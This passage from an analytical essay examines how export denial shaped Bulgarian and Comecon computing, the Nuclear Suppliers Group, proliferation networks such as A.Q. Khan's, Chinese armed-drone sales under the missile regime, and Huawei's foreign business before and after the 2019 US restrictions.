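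Training was probably the more valuable part. In early 1973 about 6 per cent of NIPKIP's staff were away at Western firms, including Siemens in West Germany and Saab in Sweden. The US government refused to place Bulgarians in American industry, and other Western companies were often reluctant, mostly because they feared training future competitors. UNIDO's experts found placements through personal contacts. During a second project, which began in 1977, an Austrian engineer from the American chipmaker Fairchild taught the institute how to build microprocessors into its instruments and recommended Fairchild equipment. Only $9,000 of that project's budget of more than $410,000 was for equipment.

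At NIPKIP, the embargo held back parts more effectively than knowledge. Teodora Dragoeva, an engineer there, recalled that the training abroad had helped her colleagues design digital control systems. By 1978 they had their first industrial digital controller, ELKON. But she also recalled that they could not get electronic components from the West, which limited what they could build.

UNIDO hoped Bulgaria would pass on what it had learned. In 1977 it arranged a twinning agreement between NIPKIP and an electronics research centre in Cairo, and NIPKIP's former director moved there to run the research. Similar arrangements followed with Algeria, Jordan and Syria in the early 1980s. Western technology thus reached some third countries through a Soviet ally.

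Christian and Petrov call UNIDO's role in Bulgarian electronics crucial. That seems right for NIPKIP but less certain for the industry as a whole. UNIDO's contribution to NIPKIP came up only once in the Politburo's discussions, in January 1968, and specialists at Bulgaria's computer institutes did not mention it in interviews. Christian and Petrov suggest that officials played down foreign help because it spoiled the story of socialist cooperation. Another possible reason is that UNIDO's money was small compared with the Fujitsu licence and the Soviet orders.

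### What India wanted from Bulgaria

India was Bulgaria's largest market in Asia. Petrov's article *The rose and the lotus* (2019) covers Bulgarian electronics in India from 1967 to 1989 at length. Within Comecon, a specialisation agreement did much to secure customers for Bulgaria. In India, Bulgarian sellers had to compete with Western firms such as IBM and with their East European allies, while the government increasingly protected local industry. According to Petrov's dissertation, they learned marketing, negotiation, advertising and servicing, and later used these skills with their socialist customers.

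India wanted to make electronics as well as buy them. In August 1977 Bulgaria initiated a UNIDO meeting between Comecon and 20 developing countries, where the Indian side pressed for exchanges of information and expertise in new industries. Secret annexes to the Indian report, which Christian and Petrov found in the National Archives of India, assess what each East European state could offer and rate Bulgaria favourably because its engineering industries complemented India's. A working group was to identify components the two countries could produce jointly, and they eventually aimed to sell automatic oscilloscopes and hard drives together in other countries.

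The Indian government was therefore comparing suppliers and asking them for the means to become less dependent on them. Consistent with this aim, Indian engineers came to NIPKIP through UNIDO in the mid-1980s to study its industrial controllers so that they could develop similar ones at home. In 1985 two Bulgarians spent three months in Bombay helping them.

India does not seem to have depended on Bulgaria. Trade between the two countries grew from 26 million rubles in 1970 to over 130 million in 1981, according to The Caravan's *Culture Vulture* (2018), but Bulgaria mainly offered fertiliser, chemicals and steel. India traded far more with the Soviet Union, and IBM and other Western firms competed for its computer orders. New Left Review's *Bulgarian Dreams*, another review of *Balkan Cyberia*, calls Bulgarian electronics decisive in the development of India's technology industry, which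 is hard to reconcile with the trade described in The Caravan. There is better evidence that India influenced the Bulgarians who learned to sell there.

### Members drifting apart by 1982

By the early 1980s the bloc's members were getting their technology in increasingly different ways. Klaus Krakat, of a West Berlin research office that studied the East German economy, surveyed their computer industries in 1982. He found that a technology gap had been widening inside Comecon since about 1980, with East Germany and Hungary in the lead. An English translation of the survey appeared in JPRS's *East Europe Report* (1983), a US government series.

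Of the two leaders, Hungary relied on cooperation, licensing and supply contracts with Western firms, which also helped its manufacturers sell in the West. East Germany preferred to develop its own products, although it still bought Western computers and measured itself against Western designs. The Soviet Union was the bloc's largest computer maker but could not meet its own demand, so it imported from its allies and from the West. Krakat reported that the Soviet Union had installed almost every well-known Western make at important points in its economy. He thought only the Reagan administration's stricter embargo had narrowed this Western supply.

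One weakness of Krakat's ranking is that he based it largely on what each country exhibited at the Leipzig and Hannover trade fairs. Leipzig was East Germany's home fair. The Soviet Union sent nothing to Hannover in 1982, and Krakat suspected that it probably kept its best technology for the military. A country with plenty of military orders and a shortage of computers at home also has little reason to exhibit in Hannover.

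His evidence also shows that the members still worked together. Hungary's Videoton and East Germany's Robotron were strengthening their cooperation, and the East German optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena had developed its new chipmaking equipment with Soviet partners. The members increasingly got their technology from different sources but still sold much of what they made to one another. Their sources diverged while the American embargo was getting stricter, which fits poorly with the idea that denial pushes its targets together.

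### The end of the protected market

Robotron, a bloc manufacturer, depended heavily on Soviet orders for its PC 1715 personal computer. About 50,000 of the 93,000 it built between 1985 and 1990 went to the Soviet Union, according to Preußler and Weise. Most of Robotron's remaining product lines stopped in 1990. That year it made 20 samples of a computer compatible with IBM's 1984 PC/AT and ten of a new workstation, a version of which it had planned for 1993.

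One exception was the NEWA 1M, a control computer that Robotron had developed for Soviet telephone exchanges. A successor firm kept making it until 1991. It was part of a larger system that the customer could not easily replace, whereas a Soviet office could switch to another make of personal computer fairly quickly.

The bloc's governments had protected this trade by planning it and by settling accounts in a currency of little use elsewhere. A Soviet buyer with rubles and no dollars could not buy a Japanese disk drive, so a Bulgarian one did not have to be as good. In July 1990 East Germany adopted the West German mark, and in January 1991 the members of Comecon began to trade with one another in hard currency. A Soviet enterprise that now needed dollars to buy a Bulgarian drive could buy a Japanese one instead. Comecon dissolved later that year.

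Bulgaria privatised its computer industry and then quickly dismantled it. Sources differ on whether this was avoidable. Kandilarov says the new government's policy for the transition to a market economy "literally destroyed" the industry. New Left Review also describes the loss of state support as decisive, and contrasts Bulgaria with South Korea and Taiwan, where governments continued to back electronics. Duančić emphasises that Bulgaria relied on a captive market, and that by the 1980s the investment it needed to stay competitive was already becoming unaffordable.

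A slower transition might have saved some of Bulgaria's factories, but probably not the industry at its old size. Most of its customers had been unable to buy elsewhere, unlike the Western customers South Korean and Taiwanese firms had long sold to, and Bulgaria would have lost them whatever its government did. East Germany's industry collapsed in the same years under quite different policies, after the much richer West Germany had absorbed the country.

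The people who worked in the industry fared better than its plants, although unevenly. Some senior managers already had foreign contacts and did well in business, and thousands of engineers emigrated or found skilled work at home. The factory workers, most of them women, lost their jobs.

The installed computers outlasted the companies that had made them, and some East German Ryads kept running until 1995. An office could not quickly replace its main computer, because its programs and records were on it. But many Ryad users could in principle move their programs to a Western IBM-compatible machine, so the decision to copy IBM probably made it easier for customers to switch in the 1990s.

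### Whether denial had held the group together

Members stopped buying from one another once they were free to buy elsewhere, so the collapse seems to suggest that the embargo had held the group together. But these events alone cannot show how much the embargo mattered, because several barriers fell at about the same time. CoCom relaxed its controls on computers in 1990 but did not close until 1994, while the planned trade and the ruble accounts were gone by early 1991.

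The earlier record suggests that money and planning mattered more than denial for ordinary computers. CoCom usually approved their sale, and an East European ministry without hard currency could not have bought an IBM computer even without an embargo. Denial probably mattered more for the most advanced machines and for components, as Dragoeva found. Bulgaria is also a difficult case for the theory. It had a Japanese licence, UN experts and engineers training at Siemens, yet it was among the members most committed to the bloc's market because it made so much money there.

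In the standard account, put forward by the historian Charles Maier among others, weak computing kept the Eastern bloc out of the information age and contributed to the fall of communism. Petrov objects that this account leaves out the small states and the people who did enter the information age. He shows that Bulgaria had skilled engineers, international contacts and very large sales.

Backward computers could still sell well, though. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Robotron Computer (1970)*, East Germany fell behind Western innovation during the 1970s but exported its computers with great success inside the Eastern economic zone. In 1978, Goodman and Davis called Ryad backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable technological, political and economic importance. The bloc's working methods added to the lag. According to the Russian Virtual Computer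 Museum, Soviet engineers developed computers and their chips at the same time, and a new computer took at least three years to design, so its main components were out of date by the time a customer received it.

Petrov's evidence is therefore a good reason to reject the idea that nothing in the bloc worked, but it does not show that Bulgarian computers could have competed without protection. The industry may have benefited from a leaky embargo. It needed enough foreign technology to stay ahead of its partners, which it got from Fujitsu, UNIDO and its spies, and it needed Western manufacturers to stay mostly out of the Soviet market. The changes after 1989 made Western components easier to get, but by then the industry was losing its customers.

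## When rival suppliers did and did not share export rules, 1974 to 2025

While CoCom restricted what the Soviet Union could buy, Soviet diplomats met with several CoCom governments to write common rules for nuclear exports. A supplier can therefore accept the same export rules as the states that deny it technology. Other suppliers stayed outside such rules. In the 1990s, North Korea and a Pakistani network sold missiles and nuclear equipment to countries that could not easily buy them elsewhere. In the 2010s, China sold armed drones to American partners, including some that Washington had turned down.

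### Nuclear exports

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device and described it as a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had sold India, and the United States had supplied heavy water, which some reactors need to run. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that the American safeguards had been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

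Safeguards are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 already required them on nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons. But the treaty covered goods and not know-how, and it did nothing to discourage suppliers from selling enrichment plants, which concentrate the useful form of uranium, or reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel. Both types of plant can make bomb material. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty.

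In August 1974 Kissinger decided to approach Moscow and Paris about a group of nuclear suppliers. His advisers assumed that the Soviet Union should take part from the start. It was not yet a major nuclear exporter but could become one, and it had co-sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They were less sure how Moscow would react to being the only communist state among American allies, and suggested assuring it that Soviet allies could join later. The State Department cabled its Moscow embassy on 17 October, and by late December the Soviet Union had agreed to attend.

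France was harder to persuade than the Soviet Union. French diplomats feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and West Germany and Japan were unlikely to take part without France. Kissinger persuaded the French in April 1975 by promising that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and meet in confidence. In practice, consensus meant that no rule could be stricter than the most reluctant member would accept.

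The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met in London that month and settled their guidelines in November. These founders became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Each supplier was to get the buyer's assurance that it would not make nuclear explosives with its purchases, and to insist on physical security for the material and plants. Suppliers were also to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and to consult one another about sensitive cases. They could transfer items on a "trigger list" only under IAEA safeguards. The list ranged from reactors and heavy water to know-how for operating gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

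Each government applied the guidelines, which were not a treaty, through its own export decisions. An international agency carried out the inspections in the buyer's country, so the United States and the Soviet Union did not have to open their own weapons plants to each other. The members disagreed about how much to inspect. Canada wanted "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, but France would accept safeguards only on what a contract supplied. A buyer could therefore let inspectors into an imported reactor and keep them out of a plant it had built itself.

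Moscow had its own reason to worry about such sales. It began giving China nuclear help in 1955, but became alarmed by Mao Zedong's ambitions and cancelled the cooperation in 1961, three years before China's first nuclear test. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) argues that this experience made Moscow sympathetic to concerns about India's alleged misuse of Canadian and American supplies. This is plausible, but the declassified documents are American and show only what Washington expected of the Soviet Union. Joining also required little sacrifice from Moscow, which had few nuclear exports to give up.

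The rivals could join the agreement without trusting each other with their own technology. The other six founders all belonged to CoCom, whose atomic energy list still applied to the Soviet Union. East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia joined the suppliers in 1976, along with four Western countries. The group stopped meeting after 1978 because its members could not agree on the next steps, including full-scope safeguards. It met again only after the Gulf War revealed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme. It then adopted full-scope safeguards, although it later made an exception for India. It now has 48 members and is still voluntary, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

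Rival suppliers that share export rules can leave a buyer with no other supplier, but the buyer may still be able to build the technology itself, as the designers of Ryad did. George Vest, a senior State Department official, told Kissinger in January 1976 that the guidelines could not prevent a country from developing nuclear technology on its own. India already had scientists who wanted to do so. Sood describes how some of its nuclear establishment came to treat self-reliance as an article of faith and foreign technology as a heresy.

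### Suppliers outside the group

The trigger list left out dual-use equipment, and in 1978 and 1979 British officials discovered that a Pakistani network was trying to buy inverters, electrical devices for running centrifuges. A.Q. Khan, who led the network, had worked at a Dutch plant of the European enrichment company Urenco. In 1975 he had taken its design information and a list of its suppliers to Pakistan, and by the 1990s his network was selling as well as buying.

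Braun and Chyba (2004), in *Proliferation Rings*, argued that such sales could eventually make export controls irrelevant. They distinguished trade among developing countries outside the supplier groups from leaks and sales of technology by countries within them. A developing country that has mastered missiles but not enrichment can swap technology with one in the opposite position. Both save time and money and gain a product to sell. As more of these countries learn to manufacture the parts, they need the established suppliers less, and rules that bind only those suppliers lose their effect.

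Their main example is a barter deal between Pakistan and North Korea. In the mid-1980s the United States supplied Pakistan with 40 F-16 aircraft, which Pakistan could have modified to carry nuclear weapons. In October 1990 the United States invoked a law against aiding a nuclear-armed Pakistan, ended most military aid and withheld the F-16s Pakistan still had on order. Pakistan had also arranged to buy 34 M-11 missiles from China, but by the early 1990s the United States was pressing China to observe limits on missile sales. Pakistan then turned to North Korea, which reportedly provided plans for its Nodong missile as early as 1993. Pakistan tested its own version in April 1998. It was short of hard currency and reportedly paid North Korea with centrifuge blueprints and components.

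Being denied the F-16s may have pushed Pakistan towards an excluded supplier, but Pakistan had another reason to choose the Nodong. The missile could reach at least 1,000 kilometres, against 300 for the M-11, which put many more targets in India within range. Pakistan might have wanted it even if the F-16s had arrived.

North Korea bought several Soviet-made Scud missiles from Egypt in the late 1970s, worked out how to make them and developed them further. It later sold missiles to Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Pakistan, Syria and Yemen. Neither North Korea nor these customers belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime, the main agreement on missile exports, so Braun and Chyba concluded that the sales broke no agreement.

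Khan's network was less like trade between states. In 1994 and 1995 one of its businessmen sold Iran two containers of used Pakistani centrifuge equipment for $3 million. The network offered Libya an almost complete enrichment plant and a nuclear weapon design, and probably earned about $100 million. A Malaysian firm made centrifuge parts, which went through Dubai to hide their destination. European engineers who had once worked for Urenco's suppliers also helped. In October 2003 officials in the Italian port of Taranto stopped a German-owned ship carrying parts for several thousand centrifuges to Libya, and in December Libya renounced its programme. Khan confessed in 2004, but how much Pakistani governments knew remains disputed.

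The network was only partly outside the supplier group's reach, because its designs came from a European company and many of its experts were European. When North Korea needed strong aluminium tubes for some 4,000 centrifuges, its agents reportedly bought British-made ones from a German company, and the shipment got no further than Egypt. Braun and Chyba considered this a success for export controls, but they worried more about a future in which countries like North Korea could make everything among themselves.

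*Ringing In Proliferation* disputes how much these networks helped. Its technical review found that Iran, North Korea and Libya had not significantly shortened the time they needed to develop nuclear weapons. Braun and Chyba had suggested that North Korea might halve the usual time for enriching uranium, but they relied on a CIA forecast, not a working plant. A blueprint evidently saves less time than it seems to, because the buyer still has to learn to run thousands of delicate machines together. The rings argument is stronger for missiles, because North Korea could make them itself and deliver them in working order.

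Through inspections, the common rules also had some effect on sellers who had never accepted them. Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the IAEA could inspect its facilities wherever the equipment had come from. In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium there. Iran said the traces had arrived on imported equipment, and the evidence suggested that the equipment came from Pakistan. The discovery came years after the sale, but inspectors would have found nothing if the rules had applied only to sellers.

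### Chinese drones and the missile regime

The United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It now has 35 members. Like the nuclear guidelines, it is voluntary, and each government applies it through national law. Its strictest rules cover Category I, which includes missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members should apply a "strong presumption to deny" these exports, whatever their purpose, but may approve them on rare occasions. They have more freedom to approve exports in Category II, which includes less capable drones.

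The Missile Technology Control Regime included drones because most of those in 1987 were either short-range surveillance craft or one-way targets for testing missiles. Later models could stay in the air for hours, fire weapons and return, much like crewed aircraft. China is not a member, although it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). China says the drones it exports fall just below the regime's Category I limits.

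The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Jordan, all American partners, tried to buy American drones before turning to China. In 2013 the UAE signed a contract for the Predator XP, an unarmed version of the American Predator drone. After the United States refused it an armed type, it bought the Chinese Wing Loong II, as The Economist's *Predator pricing* reports. Jordan asked for the same unarmed drone, but the Obama administration refused in 2015 without giving a reason, according to the Middle East Institute. By May 2018 Jordan was displaying Chinese-built drones at a military exhibition. The defence news site C4ISRNET reports in *Strict export regulations may be costing US industry billions in foreign sales* that the United States also turned down Saudi Arabia.

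China's exports grew very quickly. Wezeman, Fleurant and colleagues (2019), in *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2018*, a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counted deliveries of armed drones:

| Supplier | 2009–13 | 2014–18 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10, to 2 countries | 153, to 13 countries |
| United States | 3, to Britain | 5, to Britain |

CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*, which also covers a few unarmed models, counts 181 Chinese drones delivered from 2008 to 2018. The shares it gives for the main buyers work out to about 40 drones for the UAE, 35 for Saudi Arabia, 28 for Egypt and 25 for Pakistan. By early 2023, SIPRI had counted 282 Chinese combat drones delivered to 17 countries over the previous decade, compared with 12 American ones delivered to France and Britain, according to LatestLY.

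It is harder to show that American refusals caused these sales. The best statistical evidence comes from *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), a study of which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Until 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely to do both, which the study attributes to China's entry into the market. In *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a Majalla article for general readers, the same scholars counted 18 countries that obtained armed drones from 2011 to 2019. Eleven bought them from China, and nine of those eleven were not democracies.

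This shows Chinese supply mattered, but a country might have preferred the Chinese product even if Washington had been willing to sell its own. Chinese drones were much cheaper and came with fewer conditions. American rules in 2015 required buyers to respect international law and not to use drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people, and Washington could cut off spare parts if they broke these rules. Even France once needed American permission to deploy its armed drones.

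The case that American refusals led countries to buy from China is strongest for the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Jordan, which had asked the United States first. It is weak for Pakistan, which had been China's main arms customer in every five-year period since 1991 and got 70 per cent of its arms imports from China in 2014–18. Many who blame the refusals also wanted looser rules. An analyst told FlightGlobal that the strict American reading of the regime had "forced" the Saudis and Emiratis to buy Chinese, and added that General Atomics, the maker of the Predator drone, would benefit most from a change.

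Washington's decisions to refuse or approve sales reflected its own judgement about buyers as well as the regime's common rule. General Atomics had offered the Predator XP as a drone that complied with the regime, so the regime does not easily explain why Washington refused to let Jordan buy one. The regime also allowed rare exceptions, which the United States made for several European allies.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE bought one type of weapon, armed drones, from China and most other types from the United States, so they did not become dependent on China for arms in general. In 2014–18 the United States supplied 68 per cent of Saudi Arabia's arms imports and 64 per cent of the UAE's, and China was not among the top three suppliers to either. Armed drones made up less than 0.4 per cent of the world's arms transfers.

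### How Washington loosened its own rules

The United States first tried to get other suppliers to accept common standards for drone exports. In 2016 the Obama administration proposed an international agreement, which 53 countries supported, according to the Center for Public Integrity. China never joined the discussions, and they ended without an agreement.

The Trump administration then tried to relax the missile regime, proposing from 2017 that members treat some slower drones as Category II, which has more lenient rules. It argued that foreign competitors were taking American firms' customers. Two years of talks produced no agreement. In July 2020, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the United States acted alone and moved certain Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour into Category II. The Biden administration kept the policy. The change did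 not win back the market quickly, since the American deliveries SIPRI recorded up to early 2023 still went only to France and Britain.

In September 2025 the State Department went further and began to review drone exports as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy the more than 100 MQ-9 drones it had requested that spring, according to Al-Monitor (2025). *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes an unnamed US official as saying the policy would make the United States the leading supplier instead of "ceding that space to Turkey and China". In August 2026 the Commerce Department also eased its drone controls, partly because some of the items had become available worldwide, according to the law firm Steptoe. The United States, a founder of the regime, had now accepted the foreign availability argument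 for loosening its own controls.

Saudi Arabia asked for about three times as many American drones as it had received from China by 2018, which suggests that a country can buy from an excluded supplier and still want the leader's product. But Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could help justify weaker rules for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles.

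### Why rivals shared rules for reactors but not for drones

The nuclear negotiations were easier partly because few countries had the technology. Seven governments could write useful rules in 1975, though if France had refused to join, two of the others would probably have stayed out too. The drone market had more sellers. Israel and Turkey were major exporters, and Iran and the UAE also delivered a few armed drones in 2014–18. A promise from China to follow export rules would have helped, but its customers might have bought from other countries.

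In the nuclear case, the rivals also feared the same buyers. Kissinger said that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States, and the Soviet Union had a nuclear-armed China on its border. Neither Washington nor Beijing had as much reason to fear a Saudi or Emirati drone. American officials worried about misuse and weakening the missile rules, while China could sell to those countries and improve its relations with them.

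Inspectors can verify more about nuclear material than about drones. In 1992 they swabbed surfaces at a North Korean site and found traces showing that the country had recently extracted plutonium. They can still miss centrifuge plants, which can be small and easy to hide. Drones are easy enough to count, but disputes are often about whom the owner attacks with them, and no international agency checks that. The United States monitors how its own exports are used, but this doesn't cover Chinese exports.

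The Soviet Union had a say over the rules it was to follow because it took part in the negotiations. China had promised to follow missile guidelines that it had not helped to write and, as a non-member of the regime, could not amend. Membership might have made China more willing to cooperate, but it would not have guaranteed restraint. The United States, which had helped to found the regime, reinterpreted the rules when the other members would not change them.

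These conditions occurred together, so we cannot tell from the three cases how much each one mattered. Shared fear seems the most important, because it gave Moscow a reason to join the nuclear talks and France a reason to compromise. Timing probably helped too, since the Soviet Union joined before it had much of an export business to lose, whereas by 2016 China was becoming the world's largest exporter of armed drones.

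## Huawei's networks and cloud abroad before and after the 2019 restrictions

Huawei was already selling networks in most of the world when the United States put it on the Entity List in May 2019. This makes it a better test of denial than Ryad, because one can compare its foreign business before and after the listing. The same comparison is impossible for Ryad, since CoCom's embargo was more than twenty years old when the first Ryads went into production.

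Comparing Huawei's business before and after the 2019 listing does not perfectly isolate the effect of the restrictions, though. A committee of the US Congress called Huawei a security risk in 2012, and the large American phone companies avoided it. Australia excluded it from 5G nine months before the listing. Soon after the listing, the pandemic and a burst of 5G construction in China both affected Huawei's sales for reasons that had little to do with American policy.

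### How Huawei grew abroad

Ren Zhengfei, a former army engineer, founded Huawei in 1987. The company began by making phone switches, which connect calls, and later moved into whole networks, phones and cloud services, according to the World Economic Forum's *5 things to know about Chinese tech giant Huawei* (2019). It won its first contract outside mainland China in Hong Kong in 1996, then looked for customers in Russia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America. Huawei was also selling to rich countries long before 2019. In 2005 British Telecom chose it as a supplier for a new national network, and its contracts abroad were worth more than those at home for the first time.

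Huawei entered many of these markets by charging low prices, and Chinese state banks helped its customers pay. In 2004 the China Development Bank offered up to $10 billion in credit to support Huawei's foreign business, and in 2009 it raised the limit to $30 billion. Customers may not have borrowed the full amount. But a phone company in a poor country that might otherwise have found no lender could borrow to buy Huawei equipment and repay the loan from its subscribers' fees. Huawei also built the networks, trained the staff and often maintained the equipment for years, so a small operator could manage with few engineers.

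Huawei supplied about 70 per cent of Africa's 4G networks, according to a widely repeated estimate. The estimate is usually quoted without a method and may include networks that have only some Huawei equipment. The company's accounts are more reliable, but they group Africa with Europe and the Middle East. Huawei's 2018 revenue was 204.5 billion yuan in that combined region and 47.9 billion in the Americas, according to Converge Digest's *Huawei posts 2018 revenue*.

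Huawei's growth abroad was uneven even before the listing. Forrester's *Huawei Global Analyst Summit 2018* reports that in 2017 growth slowed from 23 to 5 per cent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and from 37 to 10 per cent in Asia Pacific, while revenue in the Americas shrank by 11 per cent. Growth recovered strongly in 2018, and Huawei attributed much of that year's 24 per cent rise in Europe, the Middle East and Africa to smartphones, according to BusinessLIVE's *Africa helps boost Huawei's sales in 2018* (2019). A good part of the foreign business that the United States was about to restrict was therefore in phones, which people replace every few years, much sooner than operators replace their networks.

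Price, credit and service are enough to explain Huawei's expansion in its first two decades abroad. Its customers had not been denied other suppliers' technology. Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, the main alternatives in mobile networks, would readily have sold to a Kenyan or Brazilian operator. Before the 2019 restrictions, Huawei itself could also buy American chips and software.

### How a financed contract ties in the buyer

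A concessional loan from the state-owned Export-Import Bank of China normally goes to a government and requires a Chinese contractor. At least half of the goods and services usually have to come from China. The borrower therefore chooses its lender and supplier together and can't easily change the supplier later without losing the loan.

In 2016 Huawei agreed to build a submarine cable network linking Papua New Guinea's coastal towns, mostly with money from the Export-Import Bank. Two years later Australia, Japan and the United States offered to help build the country's internet network instead. The government refused because it had a contract with Huawei and the work was more than half finished. Accepting the offer would have meant breaking that contract and paying for a second network.

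The government also bought a national identity system from Huawei, under a contract signed in 2012, and a $53 million government data centre, which Huawei completed in 2018. CSIS's *Huawei's Global Cloud Strategy* (2021) reports that a leaked assessment found the data centre's security systematically poor, and that the building fell into disrepair because planners had not set aside enough money to run it. It also reports that the identity system had registered only a small fraction of citizens by 2018, and that the government never signed a maintenance agreement, despite constant technical faults, because it considered the price too high.

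Maintenance could have tied Papua New Guinea to Huawei more closely than the original purchases did, because a customer that relies on a system has to keep paying whoever can repair it. But the government stopped using the data centre properly and was left with the cost. A financed contract can therefore leave a country in debt without making it depend much on the supplier, so the number of contracts does not measure dependence.

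Serbia's experience shows how one Huawei project can lead to another. China gave a $2 million grant for Huawei equipment in a data centre in Kragujevac. In November 2019, a few months before the centre opened, Serbia signed another agreement for Huawei to supply cloud infrastructure and a national AI platform to its national data centre, with a $13 million Chinese grant. Serbia owed nothing for the equipment, but CSIS points out that low initial costs can distract buyers from the later costs of security, operation and maintenance.

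In mobile networks the tie is partly technical. Most operators first introduced 5G in a form that still depends on the 4G core, the central computers that identify subscribers and direct their traffic. The 5G radios also have to coordinate with the 4G radios on the same masts, and in practice this worked well only when both came from the same maker. An operator with Huawei 4G radios that chose Ericsson for 5G would therefore have to replace much of its working 4G network too. The later "standalone" form of 5G has its own core and weakens this tie, but most operators have not yet offered it to a broad base of customers, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates* (2026).

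### Surveillance and government cloud

Huawei sells surveillance equipment to cities and police forces as "safe city" systems. These can include cameras, command centres, face and number-plate recognition, and software that monitors social media. For CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019), Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin searched Huawei's publicity, government websites, news articles and earlier datasets, and found 73 agreements for such systems in 52 countries up to September 2019. About 71 per cent were in countries that the American organisation Freedom House rates "partly free" or "not free", and the same share were in middle-income countries.

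Since the count ends four months after the listing, it mostly describes Huawei's position before the restrictions. It covers agreements rather than working systems, and includes deals with private companies and memoranda of understanding, which may never lead to a purchase. An agreement may cover anything from a single housing development to a whole country. *Huawei and African Safe Cities* (Shinn, 2019) lists the 16 African countries in the data, including Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius and Madagascar.

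Huawei's own figure is much higher. Its 2018 annual report listed safe city systems in more than 700 cities across more than 100 countries, and Greitens (2020) used the comparison to suggest that public debate may have underestimated the spread of Chinese surveillance technology. That is possible, because researchers who rely on published deals will miss some. But Huawei had an interest in reporting a large number and probably included many Chinese cities. Its *2021 Annual Report* also gave a figure of over 700 cities, but for customers of its whole "digital transformation" business. If both figures are right, either the 2018 figure covered more than surveillance systems or the wider business had barely grown.

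The benefits are also hard to confirm. Huawei claimed that crime in the Kenyan regions covered by its systems fell by 46 per cent in 2015. Kenyan police figures showed a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, and by 2017 reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation. Huawei also claimed, in a presentation on an unnamed city, that "citizen satisfaction" rose from 60.2 to 98.3 per cent.

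In 2021, Hillman and McCalpin did a similar count for government cloud services. They found 70 deals in 41 countries in which a foreign government or state-owned company bought data centres or online government services, such as tax systems and identity registers. About 36 per cent were in sub-Saharan Africa and 20 per cent in Asia. Huawei combined equipment with services in 60 per cent of the deals, and where the researchers could identify the lender or donor, it was nearly always Chinese.

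The deals began in 2006, according to VOA Khmer, and nearly half of those with a known start date came after the beginning of 2018. Huawei therefore signed roughly as many in the last three and a third years as in the previous twelve, and its annual rate roughly tripled. This acceleration is some evidence that restrictions pushed Huawei into these markets, but CSIS measured it from 2018, a year before the listing. Recent deals are also easier to find online than those from 2006, and demand for cloud services was rising everywhere.

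The cloud count includes deals that Huawei had only announced and omits deals that were never made public. It also counts a data centre the size of a shipping container the same as a building full of servers. Huawei claimed more than 330 government cloud projects, though CSIS thought many of those were with local governments in China. About 16 per cent of the 70 deals had security, operational or financial problems. State data centres in Ghana and Tanzania, for instance, could not attract enough users.

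### The restrictions of 2019 and 2020

The Commerce Department announced Huawei's listing on 15 May 2019, and it took effect the next day. The licence requirement also covered Google's apps for new phones. Temporary licences let American firms continue supporting existing networks and phones until August 2020.

HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, could still order its chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. On 15 May 2020 the department changed the foreign direct product rule to cover chips that Huawei designed. Huawei could still buy another company's standard chips, so on 17 August the department extended the rule to those chips. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September.

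Other governments meanwhile restricted Huawei in their 5G networks. The main decisions were:

| Country | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | August 2018 | Barred Huawei from supplying 5G networks |
| Britain | July 2020 | No new 5G purchases after 2020, and removal from 5G by the end of 2027 |
| France | July 2020 | Permits of three to eight years for operators already using Huawei |
| Sweden | October 2020 | Barred Huawei from 5G, with removal by January 2025 |
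| Canada | May 2022 | Barred Huawei from 5G, with removal from 4G by the end of 2027 |
| Germany | July 2024 | Removal from the 5G core by the end of 2026 |

Britain's decision to remove Huawei's 5G equipment followed directly from the American chip rule. In January 2020 it had allowed Huawei a limited role outside the network core. After the United States issued the rule in May, British security officials concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its equipment around unfamiliar chips, and that they could no longer be confident of managing the risk. Restricting Huawei's chip supply therefore also helped to close one of its best markets. The government expected the removal to cost up to £2 billion and to delay 5G by two to three years in total. If a rich country needs seven years to replace one supplier's 5G equipment, a poorer country that relies more heavily on Huawei is unlikely to do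 it quickly.

### What happened to each line of business

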